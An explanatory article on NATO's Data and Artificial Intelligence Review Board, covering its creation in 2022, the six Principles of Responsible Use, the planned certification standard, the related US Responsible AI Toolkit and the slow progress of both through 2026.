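# The NATO Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB)

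## What is the board, and why did NATO create it?

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) is a panel of national experts within NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American states. Its task is to turn agreed principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in defence into something project teams can follow. On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to establish the board, which first met on 7 February 2023. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, still lists the board as the "focal point" of NATO's efforts to govern the responsible development and use of AI. Much of the board's work is unpublished, and outsiders know about it mainly from official summaries, announcements and remarks by officials.

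### The NATO Enterprise and the Allies

The board's powers depend on a distinction between the Allies and the NATO Enterprise. The Allies are the member states, which run their own armed forces and AI programmes. The NATO Enterprise is NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies. According to an essay in The Business of Government (2025), based on an interview with NATO's chief information officer, Manfred Boudreaux-Dehmer, the Enterprise has 57 organisations, including the International Staff, the strategic commands and research facilities. Boudreaux-Dehmer pointed out that NATO has no tasking authority, meaning it cannot order member states to act. Decisions need the agreement of all 32 members.

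NATO's founding summary of the board follows this division between the Enterprise and the Allies. Within the Enterprise, the people in charge of AI and data projects "will periodically complete self-assessments", in which a team checks its own project against the principles. Once the board has issued its main planned product, a certification standard, Enterprise bodies will also ensure compliance with it. The Allies "may choose" to use the same material. For example, a translation tool for staff at NATO headquarters would fall under the board's requirements, but a targeting system that a member state builds for its own army would do so only if that state's government chose.

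Stephen Herzog and Dominika Kunertova, two researchers at ETH Zurich, regard it as a weakness that NATO has to leave the monitoring of certifications and codes of conduct to national authorities. Their *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists this among five practical challenges for NATO's technology policy.

NATO divides obligations similarly in other digital policies. Under the Alliance Digital Strategy (NATO, 2026), Enterprise bodies "shall strive" to apply the strategy's principles, while member states are "advised and strongly encouraged" to align with them. The exception is for states that join the shared networks used in NATO-led operations, which must align with the principles because the systems on those networks have to work together. The board's founding summary contains no comparable exception for an Ally that brings its own AI system to a NATO operation.

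### The six Principles of Responsible Use

NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI predate the board. The Allies and NATO committed to them in NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021. The principles cover every type of AI application throughout its life. NATO's published summary of the strategy gives each principle only a sentence or two, so it may help to imagine a tool that picks out military vehicles in satellite images.

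- Lawfulness: developers and users must comply with national and international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law "as applicable". Before a commander used the tool to help choose targets, lawyers would need to check that this use respected the rules protecting civilians.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it must be clear which humans are responsible. Someone identifiable has to answer for acting on the tool's output.
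- Explainability and traceability: an application must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national authorities must have means to verify, assess and validate it. A reviewer should be able to find out which images the developers used and how they tested the result.
- Reliability: each application needs an explicit, well-defined use case, and its developers must test its safety, security and robustness within that use case throughout its life. If they had tested the vehicle-finding tool only on desert images, its use over snow would call for new tests.
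- Governability: people must use an application for its intended functions, with appropriate interaction between human and machine. They must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. An off switch is of little use to operators who have no way of noticing that something is wrong.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias, in data sets as well as in the application itself. Elsewhere in the strategy NATO mentions bias against traits such as gender and ethnicity.

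The six principles are loosely worded. Three use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none sets an error rate, a number of tests or a required level of explanation. NATO also said that the principles do not replace existing national or international obligations. It called them a baseline, noting that some Allies already had their own principles. The loose wording probably made agreement easier among the 30 states then in NATO, but the manager of the vehicle-finding project could read all six principles and still not know whether the project complied.

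In the strategy, NATO made two promises relevant to this gap. It would "operationalise" the principles, meaning turn them into things that project teams do, and it would conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI capabilities. The commitment to assess risks covers only NATO and not the Allies.

The summary of the 2021 strategy describes AI test centres that would develop best practices and could come under DIANA, NATO's planned accelerator for defence start-ups. It does not mention a review board. The idea of a board was public by mid-2022, when Nikos Loutas, then NATO's head of data and AI policy, told a conference in London that NATO was considering "a specific board or committee" to look at how use cases were implementing the principles, TechInformed reported. Loutas also mentioned technical standards, test centres and software for detecting bias as other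 possible ways to do this.

### Why the name includes "Data"

In October 2021, ministers endorsed the Data Exploitation Framework Policy alongside the AI strategy. "Data exploitation" here means getting useful information out of data, whether by simple analysis or by AI. Under the policy, NATO aimed to treat data as a strategic resource and to ensure that people use it responsibly and in line with the Alliance's values. It wanted to achieve "information superiority" and to base decisions on data at all levels, political and military.

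The policy has seven principles of its own. NATO is to:

- treat data as a shared, strategic asset
- keep to the applicable laws and regulations
- enable people to use data, with proper custodianship
- hold good-quality data in digitised and registered form
- govern its analytics
- design for interoperability, so that different nations' systems can work together
- handle unattributed data appropriately.

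In a footnote to the principle on analytics, NATO explained that it had drawn on the AI strategy so that the way people use data to develop models and algorithms would help them comply with the six Principles of Responsible Use. Data handling affects compliance because a model tends to inherit the faults of its data, and a team that does not know where its data came from will struggle to show that it has dealt with bias or that its model is traceable.

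A year later came a Strategic Plan to carry out the data policy. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's principal political decision-making body, agreed it in October 2022, the month in which ministers agreed to create the board. NATO named eight priority areas in the plan:

- awareness of the situation in cyberspace
- awareness of the situation at sea
- analysis of publicly available information
- geospatial analysis
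- space analysis
- assessment of resilience
- automation of archiving and information management
- multi-domain operations, which combine forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

AI could be useful in all of these, though some of the work needs only conventional statistics or better record-keeping. The plan groups data work with AI. It refers to "data exploitation and AI use cases", and one of its five lines of effort is to bring both data analytics and AI into NATO's digital capabilities and decision-making.

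These documents largely explain the board's name, which its founding summary does not. NATO had two policies, one on data exploitation and one on AI, with linked principles and overlapping projects, and it assigned both to the board. Leaders of data exploitation projects must therefore carry out self-assessments, as leaders of AI projects must, so a study of shipping movements that used no machine learning could still fall under the board. Loutas called the policies "two sister initiatives". *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, described the data policy as laying foundations for AI.

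The word "data" in the board's name may matter less now than it did in 2022. In February 2023, the month of the board's first meeting, ministers endorsed a report that dropped data from NATO's list of separate emerging technologies, on the grounds that it had become part of NATO's other work. In February 2025, the Council approved a Data Strategy for the Alliance with a different set of seven principles, including that data should be discoverable, trusted and secure. Its published text assigns data governance to a senior committee, an information management authority and the chief information officer's office, and does not mention the board.

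### The decision of October 2022

When NATO announced the ministers' decision, it said the board would "govern the responsible development and use" of AI and data across the NATO Enterprise. The board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for new projects. At the same meeting, ministers also dealt with NATO's first plan for autonomous systems, which gave the board a role in applying the principles to those that use AI.

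The board has three aims, according to its founding summary. The first is to build trust internationally and among the public, innovators and the military personnel who will use the systems. The second is to guide the adoption of responsible AI by turning the principles into standards and best practices, which would give the Enterprise and the Allies a common baseline for controlling quality and reducing risk. The third is to give them a forum to compare practices and exchange views. Nguyen's slides from May 2024 repeat all three aims.

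"Govern" is a stronger word than these aims support. The founding summary gives the board the functions of producing toolkits (sets of questions, templates and tools for project teams), guiding implementation in the Enterprise and supporting the Allies. They do not include the power to inspect, reject or stop a project. Loutas has described the board in firmer terms, saying that it provides guidance, sets limits and helps the Allies to exchange information, according to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Guidance and exchange match the published functions. If the board sets limits, it presumably does so through the certification standard, which Enterprise bodies are supposed to enforce on themselves.

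### Membership and place in NATO

Each of the 32 Allies nominates one member, so a full board would have 32 national members. Nominees may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society, and their expertise in AI may be in fields such as computer science, engineering, law, philosophy or the social sciences.

In its report of the first meeting, NATO (2023) said the representatives included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts. NATO's own experts also took part, as did nominees from Finland and Sweden, which had been invited to join the Alliance but were not yet members. The report does not include the members' names or the number who came from outside government. That number would be worth knowing because governments choose all the national members, and the board is meant to win the trust of people outside government.

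The lead committee for AI at NATO is the Digital Policy Committee, a body of senior national representatives that advises the North Atlantic Council. Until December 2023 it was called the C3 Board, where C3 stood for "consultation, command and control". The review board's relationship to this committee is less clear. NATO's *Digital Policy Committee (DPC)*, a page from January 2024, lists nine panels and subject areas under the committee, including data exploitation but not the review board, though the list is not presented as complete. NATO's technology page of November 2026 presents the review board separately from the committees, next to a network for cooperation on quantum technology. Neither that page nor the founding summary states to whom the review board reports.

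### Why NATO wanted a board

NATO created the board most directly to fill a gap left by its 2021 strategy. Loutas said NATO set it up to ensure that the principles were "not just theoretical". A shared interpretation of the principles also had military value, because Allies that test and document their systems in similar ways can more easily rely on one another's systems in a joint operation.

Herzog and Kunertova, who interviewed senior officials in Brussels, add a commercial motive. During the Cold War, armed forces developed advanced technology, some of which later reached civilian markets. Now much of the technology moves from technology firms and start-ups to the military, and many of those firms' engineers do not want to do defence work. In October 2022 a group of robotics manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products, which led NATO officials to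 think about how to improve NATO's reputation in the private sector. According to Herzog and Kunertova, principles based on democratic values and human rights are a way for NATO to signal to such firms that it is ethical and can be trusted. They see the board as part of this effort, along with the four codes of responsible use that NATO had published by April 2024.

Loutas had already raised the idea of the board that summer, so the robotics pledge cannot have prompted it. But the broader explanation fits what NATO has said. Building trust comes first among the board's aims, and NATO's October 2022 announcement referred to trust "within the innovation community". Interviews with officials are good evidence of what NATO hoped to achieve, but much weaker evidence of whether any firm became more willing to work with it.

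The board's creation also had a political side. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, recalls that Allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to converge on common principles. European governments assumed that the United States would keep to those principles, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from it would comply with them. ICDS argues that this assumption no longer holds, because the second Trump administration has prioritised speed and set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy.

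The board's founding summary uses the word "must" only once, in an instruction that the board's outputs "do not raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". NATO did not define an unnecessary barrier. Every test or document that the board asks for takes time, so a project leader in a hurry can use the instruction to argue against any of them. But a standard that required nothing of projects would be unlikely to reassure the public or sceptical engineers. NATO kept the principles when it revised the AI strategy in July 2024, but its Digital Strategy of January 2026 puts adoption first, stating that the use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated", with "consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use.

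## How is the certification standard meant to work?

The board's certification standard is meant to be what NATO calls a "process standard", which lists the steps a project team must take and the records it must keep. A performance standard would instead set a result that the finished system must reach.

Suppose a team at a NATO command builds a tool that finds ships in video from coastal cameras. In tests, it finds 92 of 100 ships in clear weather and 60 of 100 in fog. The tool would fail a performance standard that required 90 of 100 in all weathers. Under a process standard, it could still go into service with its score of 60, as long as the team showed that it had tested the tool in fog, recorded the result and decided what to do about it.

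NATO had reasons to prefer a process standard. When the board first met, NATO was trying out AI in cyber defence, climate work and imagery analysis, and no single threshold would suit all three. Even for the ship tool, 60 of 100 might be useful if an operator also had radar, but dangerous if the operator relied on the tool alone. The drawback is that a team can complete every step and still produce a poor system, so a commander would learn from a certificate how the team had worked, but not necessarily how well the tool performs.

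NATO (2023) also promised that the standard would include "quality controls" and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. NATO has not published the controls, which could include performance tests.

### The planned sequence

First, the board and its subgroups are to write toolkits and the certification standard, using experience from NATO's own projects, input from Enterprise bodies and good practice from companies, universities and civil society. Project owners are then to carry out self-assessments, after which the Enterprise is to check compliance.

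Teams can begin self-assessments before the standard is ready, because they measure their projects directly against the six principles. A toolkit would be enough for them to start. Enforcement cannot begin until the standard is ready, and the board missed its original deadline of the end of 2023.

NATO has not said publicly how often project owners must assess their projects, which "NATO Enterprise stakeholders" would check compliance, or what would happen to a project that failed. It is also unclear who would issue a certificate. In civilian industry, certification usually means an outside body has checked a product or company, but NATO may mean something weaker.

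The board is to give the Allies, for whom all of this is voluntary, information it collects from its work on toolkits and Enterprise projects.

In February 2023, NATO said the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" keep new projects in line with international law and NATO's values. The founding summary mentions only the NATO Enterprise and willing Allies as users. The two descriptions are compatible if companies and ministries use the standard by choice. NATO could also require its own suppliers to follow the standard through their contracts, though neither document mentions this. If every Enterprise body followed the standard but no defence company did, the board would have met the aim of the founding summary but not that of the 2023 announcement.

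### The US toolkit

NATO has not published its toolkit. The nearest public guide is the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) reported that the department had developed a version for NATO, and *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks) described that version as "co-developed". NATO may have changed any part of the toolkit, so the questions in the US version are not evidence of what NATO's teams have to answer.

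The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released the US toolkit publicly on 14 November 2023. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the official notice, describes it as a "voluntary process" for aligning projects with the department's five AI ethical principles. These principles date from 2020 and closely resemble NATO's; both sets contain the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", for example. Only NATO's set lists lawfulness as a separate principle, but the US toolkit covers it through questions about applicable law.

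The toolkit is a web application that consists mainly of a long series of questions and a searchable list of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. CDAO's *Executive Summary* divides a system's life into seven stages, and CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* and *RAI Toolkit* contain the questions for each stage.

1. Intake: The team looks for lessons from similar projects, works out which laws and policies apply, and identifies a senior person who is accountable for the risks. It also sets the bounds of intended use and the degree of human control.
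2. Ideation: The team turns military needs into technical requirements and assesses the risks, including whether error rates stay consistent in unusual cases. It considers which automated actions will need a person's approval.
3. Assessment: Most of the questions here concern data. CDAO wants teams to consider whether they have undersampled any group and whether the data represents the conditions of use. They must also decide which type of error is worse, and whether AI suits the task at all.
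4. Development or acquisition: The team and its supplier agree who is responsible if a purchased system goes wrong. CDAO also prompts them to secure access for auditing the model and to budget for monitoring and retraining.
5. TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation): The team tests the parts separately and together, and checks how the system copes with natural disturbances, hostile attacks and human error. CDAO sets no pass mark.
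6. Integration and deployment: The team tests the system on the real hardware in its real setting, and trains the users. Other questions from CDAO concern incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
7. Use: The team watches for drift, a growing mismatch between the model and the conditions it works in, and for users who are losing their skills. CDAO expects procedures for switching off a misbehaving system or going back to an earlier version, and a plan for its retirement.

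CDAO groups the work into six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. "Hone operationalizations" means deciding how to measure whether the project is meeting a principle. CDAO gives the example of applying governability, the principle that people must be able to detect unintended consequences, to a project that detects and tracks objects. The toolkit directs the team to software that estimates the model's uncertainty or identifies inputs unlike its training data.

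The main record is a list of Statements of Concern, which the team updates throughout the system's life. Each statement describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. For the invented ship tool, one might read, "The tool may miss small boats in fog." The team also produces risk assessments, "data cards" and "model cards" that describe the data and the model, and a traceability matrix that links each version of the model to its test results. Labels on each question show who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, and whom the team should consult or inform. CDAO's *responsibility flows questionnaire* covers in more detail who monitors harms, weighs trade-offs and tests how people could misuse the system.

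CDAO marks the most important questions as "gates" and recommends that teams deal with them before moving to the next stage. Each project may have to define its own measures and thresholds for a gate, because its staff know the subject best. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the main guide to the toolkit, says that the toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own. The toolkit's records can still be useful in compulsory reviews, including those for autonomous weapons under the department's Directive 3000.09.

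CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the main sources:

- Worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military. According to DIU's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, suppliers, military partners and programme managers must answer the questions during planning, development and deployment.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. In the accompanying playbook, NIST advises organisations to set out how they test models, carry out legal reviews, and monitor and audit their systems.
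- IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. It is itself a process standard.

### What has become of the US toolkit?

CDAO later launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI in December 2024 (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). By September 2025, Johnson, the department's chief of Responsible AI, was presenting the toolkit as a means of "AI assurance" (Johnson, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, 2025). Johnson also showed a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" containing only the most essential questions.

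CDAO then apparently renamed the whole toolkit from the "Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit" to the "AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit", probably between February and August 2026. The introduction on its web page stayed nearly identical. It still describes a "self-evaluation resource" that helps projects follow the department's ethical principles, but the offer of help with "potential risks and ethical considerations" now mentions only potential risks. A separate page on CDAO's website, *AI Assurance*, contained little under its heading except the words "Coming Soon".

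The policy around the toolkit has changed more than the toolkit's text. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Under the strategy, Responsible AI is to involve models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. The toolkit's approach is very different, because the team itself sets the bounds of responsible use. GAO also found problems with staffing and collaboration. As of February 2026, CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

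In November 2026, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who oversees the office, said existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted", which presumably includes the toolkit. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office removed details of its structure and most of its leaders from its website. NATO doesn't have to change its version of the toolkit when the American one changes, but a thinly staffed US team would have less time to help NATO keep it up to date.

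### The ship-detection tool and the six principles

NATO has not published the records that its standard would require, so any account of how the invented ship tool would fare is partly a guess. The wording of the six principles and the questions in the US toolkit suggest something like this:

| Principle | What the team would probably document | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Which laws apply to the cameras, the footage and any use of the tool in targeting, and who carried out the legal review | Whether commanders may rely on the tool in fog when an attack could follow |
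| Responsibility and accountability | Who approved its use in fog, knowing the score, and who acts on its alerts | Whether those people have enough time and information to decide well |
| Explainability and traceability | Which version of the model produced the scores, where the footage came from and who labelled the ships | How much an operator needs to understand about the tool's mistakes |
| Reliability | The intended use, the tests in each kind of weather, and both scores | Whether 60 of 100 is good enough |
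| Governability | How operators would notice that fog was affecting the tool, and how they would switch it off | How thick the fog must be before they do |
| Bias mitigation | Whether the footage includes enough fog, small boats and local types of vessel | Which gaps matter, and when the team has done enough to fill them |

The reliability row shows why the exact wording of a documentation rule matters. Suppose the team tested the tool on 900 ships in clear weather and 100 in fog, with the same success rates. The tool would find 888 of the 1,000 ships, and the team could truthfully report a score of 89%. A rule that required a separate result for each condition would reveal the lower success rate in fog. The fog score of 60% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 ships. Even if those ships were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

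Neither score includes false alarms. A tool that marked every wave as a ship would find all 100 vessels but would be useless. The team would therefore also have to record false alarms and decide how many the operators could tolerate in return for fewer missed ships.

Once it had the results, the team could restrict the tool to clear weather, warn operators about fog, collect more foggy footage and try again, or accept the score as it stood. A process standard could allow any of these if the team gave its reasons and someone with authority approved them.

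If teams set their own thresholds, they could choose them after seeing their results. A team that scored 60, for example, could declare that the minimum was 55 and still comply on paper. The board could prevent this without choosing the thresholds itself, by requiring teams to fix them before testing. The US toolkit goes some way towards this, since teams consider "benchmarks of success and failure" in the third stage and do most of their testing in the fifth. But the process is voluntary, and teams can return to earlier stages.

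### Is self-assessment enough?

The people who build a system usually know its weaknesses best, and they can look for them before anyone else is involved. If the ship team had to ask early on whether its footage matched the conditions of use, it might notice the lack of fog before training the model, when the problem would be much easier to fix than once the system was at sea.

Some evidence from civilian work suggests that such questions help. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, describes a trial at the company Kainos. Managers there used cards with questions about responsible innovation in their projects, and researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers found that the cards gave structure to their teams' thinking, and the questions led people to consider whether AI was the right tool at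 all. The extra time they took was an obstacle. The evidence is modest because it comes from one company and covers managers' opinions of the cards, not how many faults they found.

Self-assessment is much weaker when the team doesn't know what it is missing. Engineers who had never seen the local fishing fleet could sincerely write that their footage was representative. Project owners also want their projects to go ahead, which makes it tempting to accept a doubtful answer. RAi UK warns that many AI toolkits create a false sense of security through "checkbox compliance" and lack meaningful measures of success beyond self-assessment. It also found little evidence that organisations widely use any of the more than 1,000 tools and frameworks in an OECD catalogue. RAi UK was assessing AI toolkits in general and did not examine NATO's.

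Self-assessments are also hard to learn from if nobody collects them. The US web application does not store a team's answers, and CDAO tells users that any copies they download will be the only ones. This helps protect sensitive details, but means CDAO cannot use the application to compare teams' answers with later failures. NATO's board is supposed to share information from Enterprise projects with the Allies, so it would presumably see at least some of the results.

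An independent check could be fairly simple. Another team, perhaps at a test centre, could run the ship tool on footage that its developers had never seen. It might find that the score in fog was 45, or that the tool missed wooden boats in all weather. NATO's principle on explainability and traceability already leaves room for such checks, because it calls for ways to verify and validate applications at NATO or national level.

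A common objection to heavier checks is that they would slow the adoption of AI, and NATO has told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers". The concern is reasonable, because existing assessments "can overwhelm a small team", a problem that Brooks says the US toolkit had to address. Reviewers are also scarce. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, when CDAO had three people in its Responsible AI posts, or one for every 126 uses. The military services have their own staff for this work, but the central office could not have examined every system closely.

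Supporters of early testing answer that it saves time later. DoD's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) calls testing in areas such as human-machine teamwork critical to avoiding "costly rework". This is plausible, since if operators stopped trusting the ship tool after a week of fog, the team would have to improve it and then regain their trust. But RAi UK found only limited evidence that toolkits speed up adoption, and Kainos found from its own experience that a responsible approach may not make projects faster, though it can improve the overall outcome.

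The sensible compromise is to make the check stricter when a mistake could do more harm. Self-assessment is probably enough for a tool that translates routine documents at headquarters, where readers would notice many of the errors. A tool that helps a commander decide which ships to attack should have an independent test. NATO's plan could accommodate this, depending on who the "stakeholders" that ensure compliance are. They could be separate testers with access to the system or the project's own managers signing a form.

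## How far have the standard and the toolkit progressed?

NATO planned to finish the certification standard by the end of 2023, but it has apparently never announced that it did. The toolkit has come further. NATO began piloting one in 2024, but in March 2026 it was still calling the work a pilot project. It has published neither the standard nor the toolkit, and either could be more advanced than its public statements suggest.

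### The missed deadline

The board first met on 7 February 2023, which gave it less than 11 months before the deadline to agree on checks that would work for data projects as well as AI. NATO also wanted the board to guide innovators and military users as they developed their projects.

On 28 November, David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told journalists that NATO expected to complete the standard by the end of the year. The remarks that C4ISRNET quoted closely followed the February announcement, including the phrase "concrete checks and balances". They are good evidence that NATO had not moved the deadline, but weaker evidence that a draft was nearly ready, because van Weel did not describe one or mention what remained to be done.

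Van Weel also said that NATO would review its AI strategy in 2024 and add language on generative AI. A standard issued in December 2023 would have been based on a strategy that NATO was about to revise. This may have contributed to the delay, which NATO has not publicly explained.

According to NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2023*, the board "worked on standards, assessments and toolkits" for certifying AI applications that year. NATO printed the report after Sweden joined in March 2024, so its staff had at least two months after the deadline to find out whether the board had met it. In the same chapter, NATO named work it had finished, including a December 2023 study of rivals' investments in new technologies across the Alliance. "Worked on" therefore probably means the board had not finished.

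Nguyen's presentation from NATO headquarters on 23 May 2024 also suggests that the board had not completed a certification standard. Nguyen listed the main milestones in NATO's technology policy, including the board's creation in 2022 and several documents from 2023, but no such standard. Most of the entries are strategies and plans, though, so Nguyen might have left out a technical standard even if the board had completed one. Another slide, on how NATO was speeding up responsible adoption, lists "Request assessments of AI and data exploitation applications", but Nguyen did not specify who would request them or whether anyone had.

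### A toolkit developed with the Pentagon

The first public evidence of a NATO toolkit comes from the US Defense Department. Johnson and Hanna reported a NATO version of the Responsible AI Toolkit in slides dated 20 February 2024, three months after the US release. They described similar work with South Korea and the US intelligence agencies as still in progress. Slides by Brooks from that August mention joint development with NATO.

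Johnson gave more detail at a Pentagon conference that autumn. The department was building a library of online guides for different users, including allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (2024). Johnson said the NATO version was based on the American one, but the developers had mapped it to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use and its "data, life cycle, and some other things". Johnson told Breaking Defense that this version was not publicly available.

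The mapping probably involved sorting the questions under NATO's headings. The American questions about applicable law, for example, would go under lawfulness. Johnson and Hanna noted that users could change some of the toolkit's labels, including those for principles, stages of development and roles. A basic NATO version might therefore have been quick to produce, which would help explain why one existed so soon after the US release. It is not publicly known how far NATO changed the questions themselves.

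Johnson hoped that such toolkits would help allies trust one another's checks. If two countries' processes were closely aligned, one might be able to accept a model the other had certified without repeating the whole review. But the countries would also need to agree on a certification process, because a toolkit alone does not certify models.

All these statements came from one Pentagon office, which had a reason to stress foreign interest in its work. According to Breaking Defense, Johnson saw the toolkit partly as a way to promote American values on AI. The officials also spoke of working with "NATO", not with the board, so it is unclear whether the board helped write the toolkit or only received it afterwards. NATO itself later referred to a pilot, which makes it very likely that a toolkit exists but does not show who wrote it.

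### The revised AI strategy

NATO released its revised AI strategy during the Washington summit, on 10 July 2024 according to NATO's guide to its AI news. The guide's only entry on the certification standard is the start of work in February 2023, but its newest entry is the strategy's release, so it would not show any later progress.

The strategy's main addition is generative AI. NATO wrote that these technologies could produce realistic material "at near-limitless volume" and that it was "vital" to use them, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also distinguished between narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and large multi-purpose models.

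This distinction creates a difficulty for the board that NATO did not discuss in the strategy. The reliability principle calls for a well-defined use case. The developers of a ship-detection tool can state theirs in a sentence, but an officer might use a general-purpose chatbot both to summarise a report and to write software. A project team could assess each use separately or restrict the chatbot to a few approved tasks, but a standard would have to specify which.

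The strategy's goals for standards are broader than the board's original task but less definite. One of its desired outcomes is a "growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools for responsible adoption. An assessment template could be a form for recording a system's intended use, tests and unresolved risks. NATO did not publish a template with the strategy, set a date for one or give a new deadline for the certification standard.

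NATO also wrote that it needed a better understanding of the organisations able to accredit and certify AI, and that it should develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certification. This casts some doubt on whether the board had completed its certification standard seven months earlier. However, NATO was discussing laboratories and skilled testers, so it may have meant the certification of finished products by specialists, whereas the board's standard covers the steps that a project team takes. NATO could have finished that standard while still knowing little about how to certify products.

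The strategy's public text never names the board, though it refers several times to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, and also names NATO's investment fund and science programme. The omission is surprising because standards, templates and reviews are close to the board's assigned work.

In its annual report for 2024, NATO said that it "continued to rely on" the board as the focal point for responsible AI, so the omission does not mean that NATO had abolished or sidelined the board. The full strategy may also contain more than the public text, as van Weel had promised only to make it "as public as we can". But because NATO did not publicly assign the new standards and templates to anyone, outsiders cannot tell whether the board is responsible for them, or whom to ask if they do not appear.

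### The pilot in NATO's annual reports

NATO first reported use of the toolkit in *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2024*, released on 24 April 2025. According to the report, the board "began to pilot a NATO Responsible AI Assessment and Toolkit" in 2024. This is probably the version that the Pentagon helped develop, given the similar name and the timing, but NATO did not mention American involvement.

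In a pilot, a few teams normally try out a tool before everyone has to use it. NATO did not disclose which teams took part, how many there were or what they found. If a team had assessed an imagery tool, for example, it would be useful to know whether the questions revealed a fault, how many hours they took to answer and whether the team changed anything as a result. The board would need the same facts to judge whether its questions helped or were just an "unnecessary barrier".

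NATO reported that the board also developed guidance in 2024 on the "opportunities and benefits of generative AI". NATO did not mention risks in that description, although the guidance may well cover them. NATO does not appear to have published the guidance.

NATO was still describing the toolkit as a pilot a year later. Secretary General Mark Rutte presented the next annual report on 26 March 2026 (NATO, 2026). NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the Responsible AI Assessment and Toolkit as an example of "pilot projects" that are "ensuring" that NATO staff use AI responsibly. "Ensuring" is a strong word for a pilot, and NATO gave no results to support it. The passage on AI also does not name the board, although the equivalent passages in the two previous years did. This may be only an editing choice, but it leaves unclear who was running the pilot by then.

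NATO kept acquiring AI while the pilot continued. In 2025, its communications agency finalised the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO, a Palantir system that uses AI to help commanders analyse data and make decisions. NATO tested it that May in an exercise involving all three of its Joint Force Commands. Maven belongs to the NATO Enterprise, so the requirement for periodic self-assessments should cover it. NATO described the purchase immediately after the toolkit pilot, but did not say whether anyone had used the toolkit on Maven. A classified assessment may exist, and if so, it would be a much better test of the toolkit than a trial on a low-risk office tool.

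The passages on AI in the three annual reports do not give a number of completed self-assessments or record that the certification standard was completed. Annual reports are selective, so these omissions are not strong evidence that no such number or completed standard exists. In the foreword to the 2024 edition, Rutte described it as "a concise overview" rather than an account of everything NATO had done.

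Still, NATO does sometimes publicise a finished standard. Its annual report for 2025 included a four-paragraph box on its first "Sense and Avoid" standard, published that August, which is meant to let uncrewed aircraft share airspace safely with other traffic. Manufacturers need to know about that standard to build compliant aircraft, whereas NATO could circulate an AI standard for its own staff internally. But in 2023 NATO said the AI standard would also help industry, and companies cannot follow a standard they have not seen. NATO could share it with selected suppliers in confidence, though this would do little to build public trust.

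### The position in late 2026

At least one outside observer considers the standard unfinished. In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid wrote that NATO had yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation in military AI, and described the certification framework as still under development. McDermid cited no unpublished documents, and so may have inferred this from the same public statements.

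McDermid also described a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a systematic way to assess AI systems against the six principles, using URREF, a model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. McDermid noted that gaps remained, including a trade-off between reducing a model's bias and keeping it accurate. For example, a change that helps a system recognise women's voices might make it slightly less accurate overall, and the six principles do not specify how much accuracy a team should give up. NATO's researchers were still proposing ways to measure compliance in 2026, so the board had probably not settled how to do it, although research often continues after a standard is in place.

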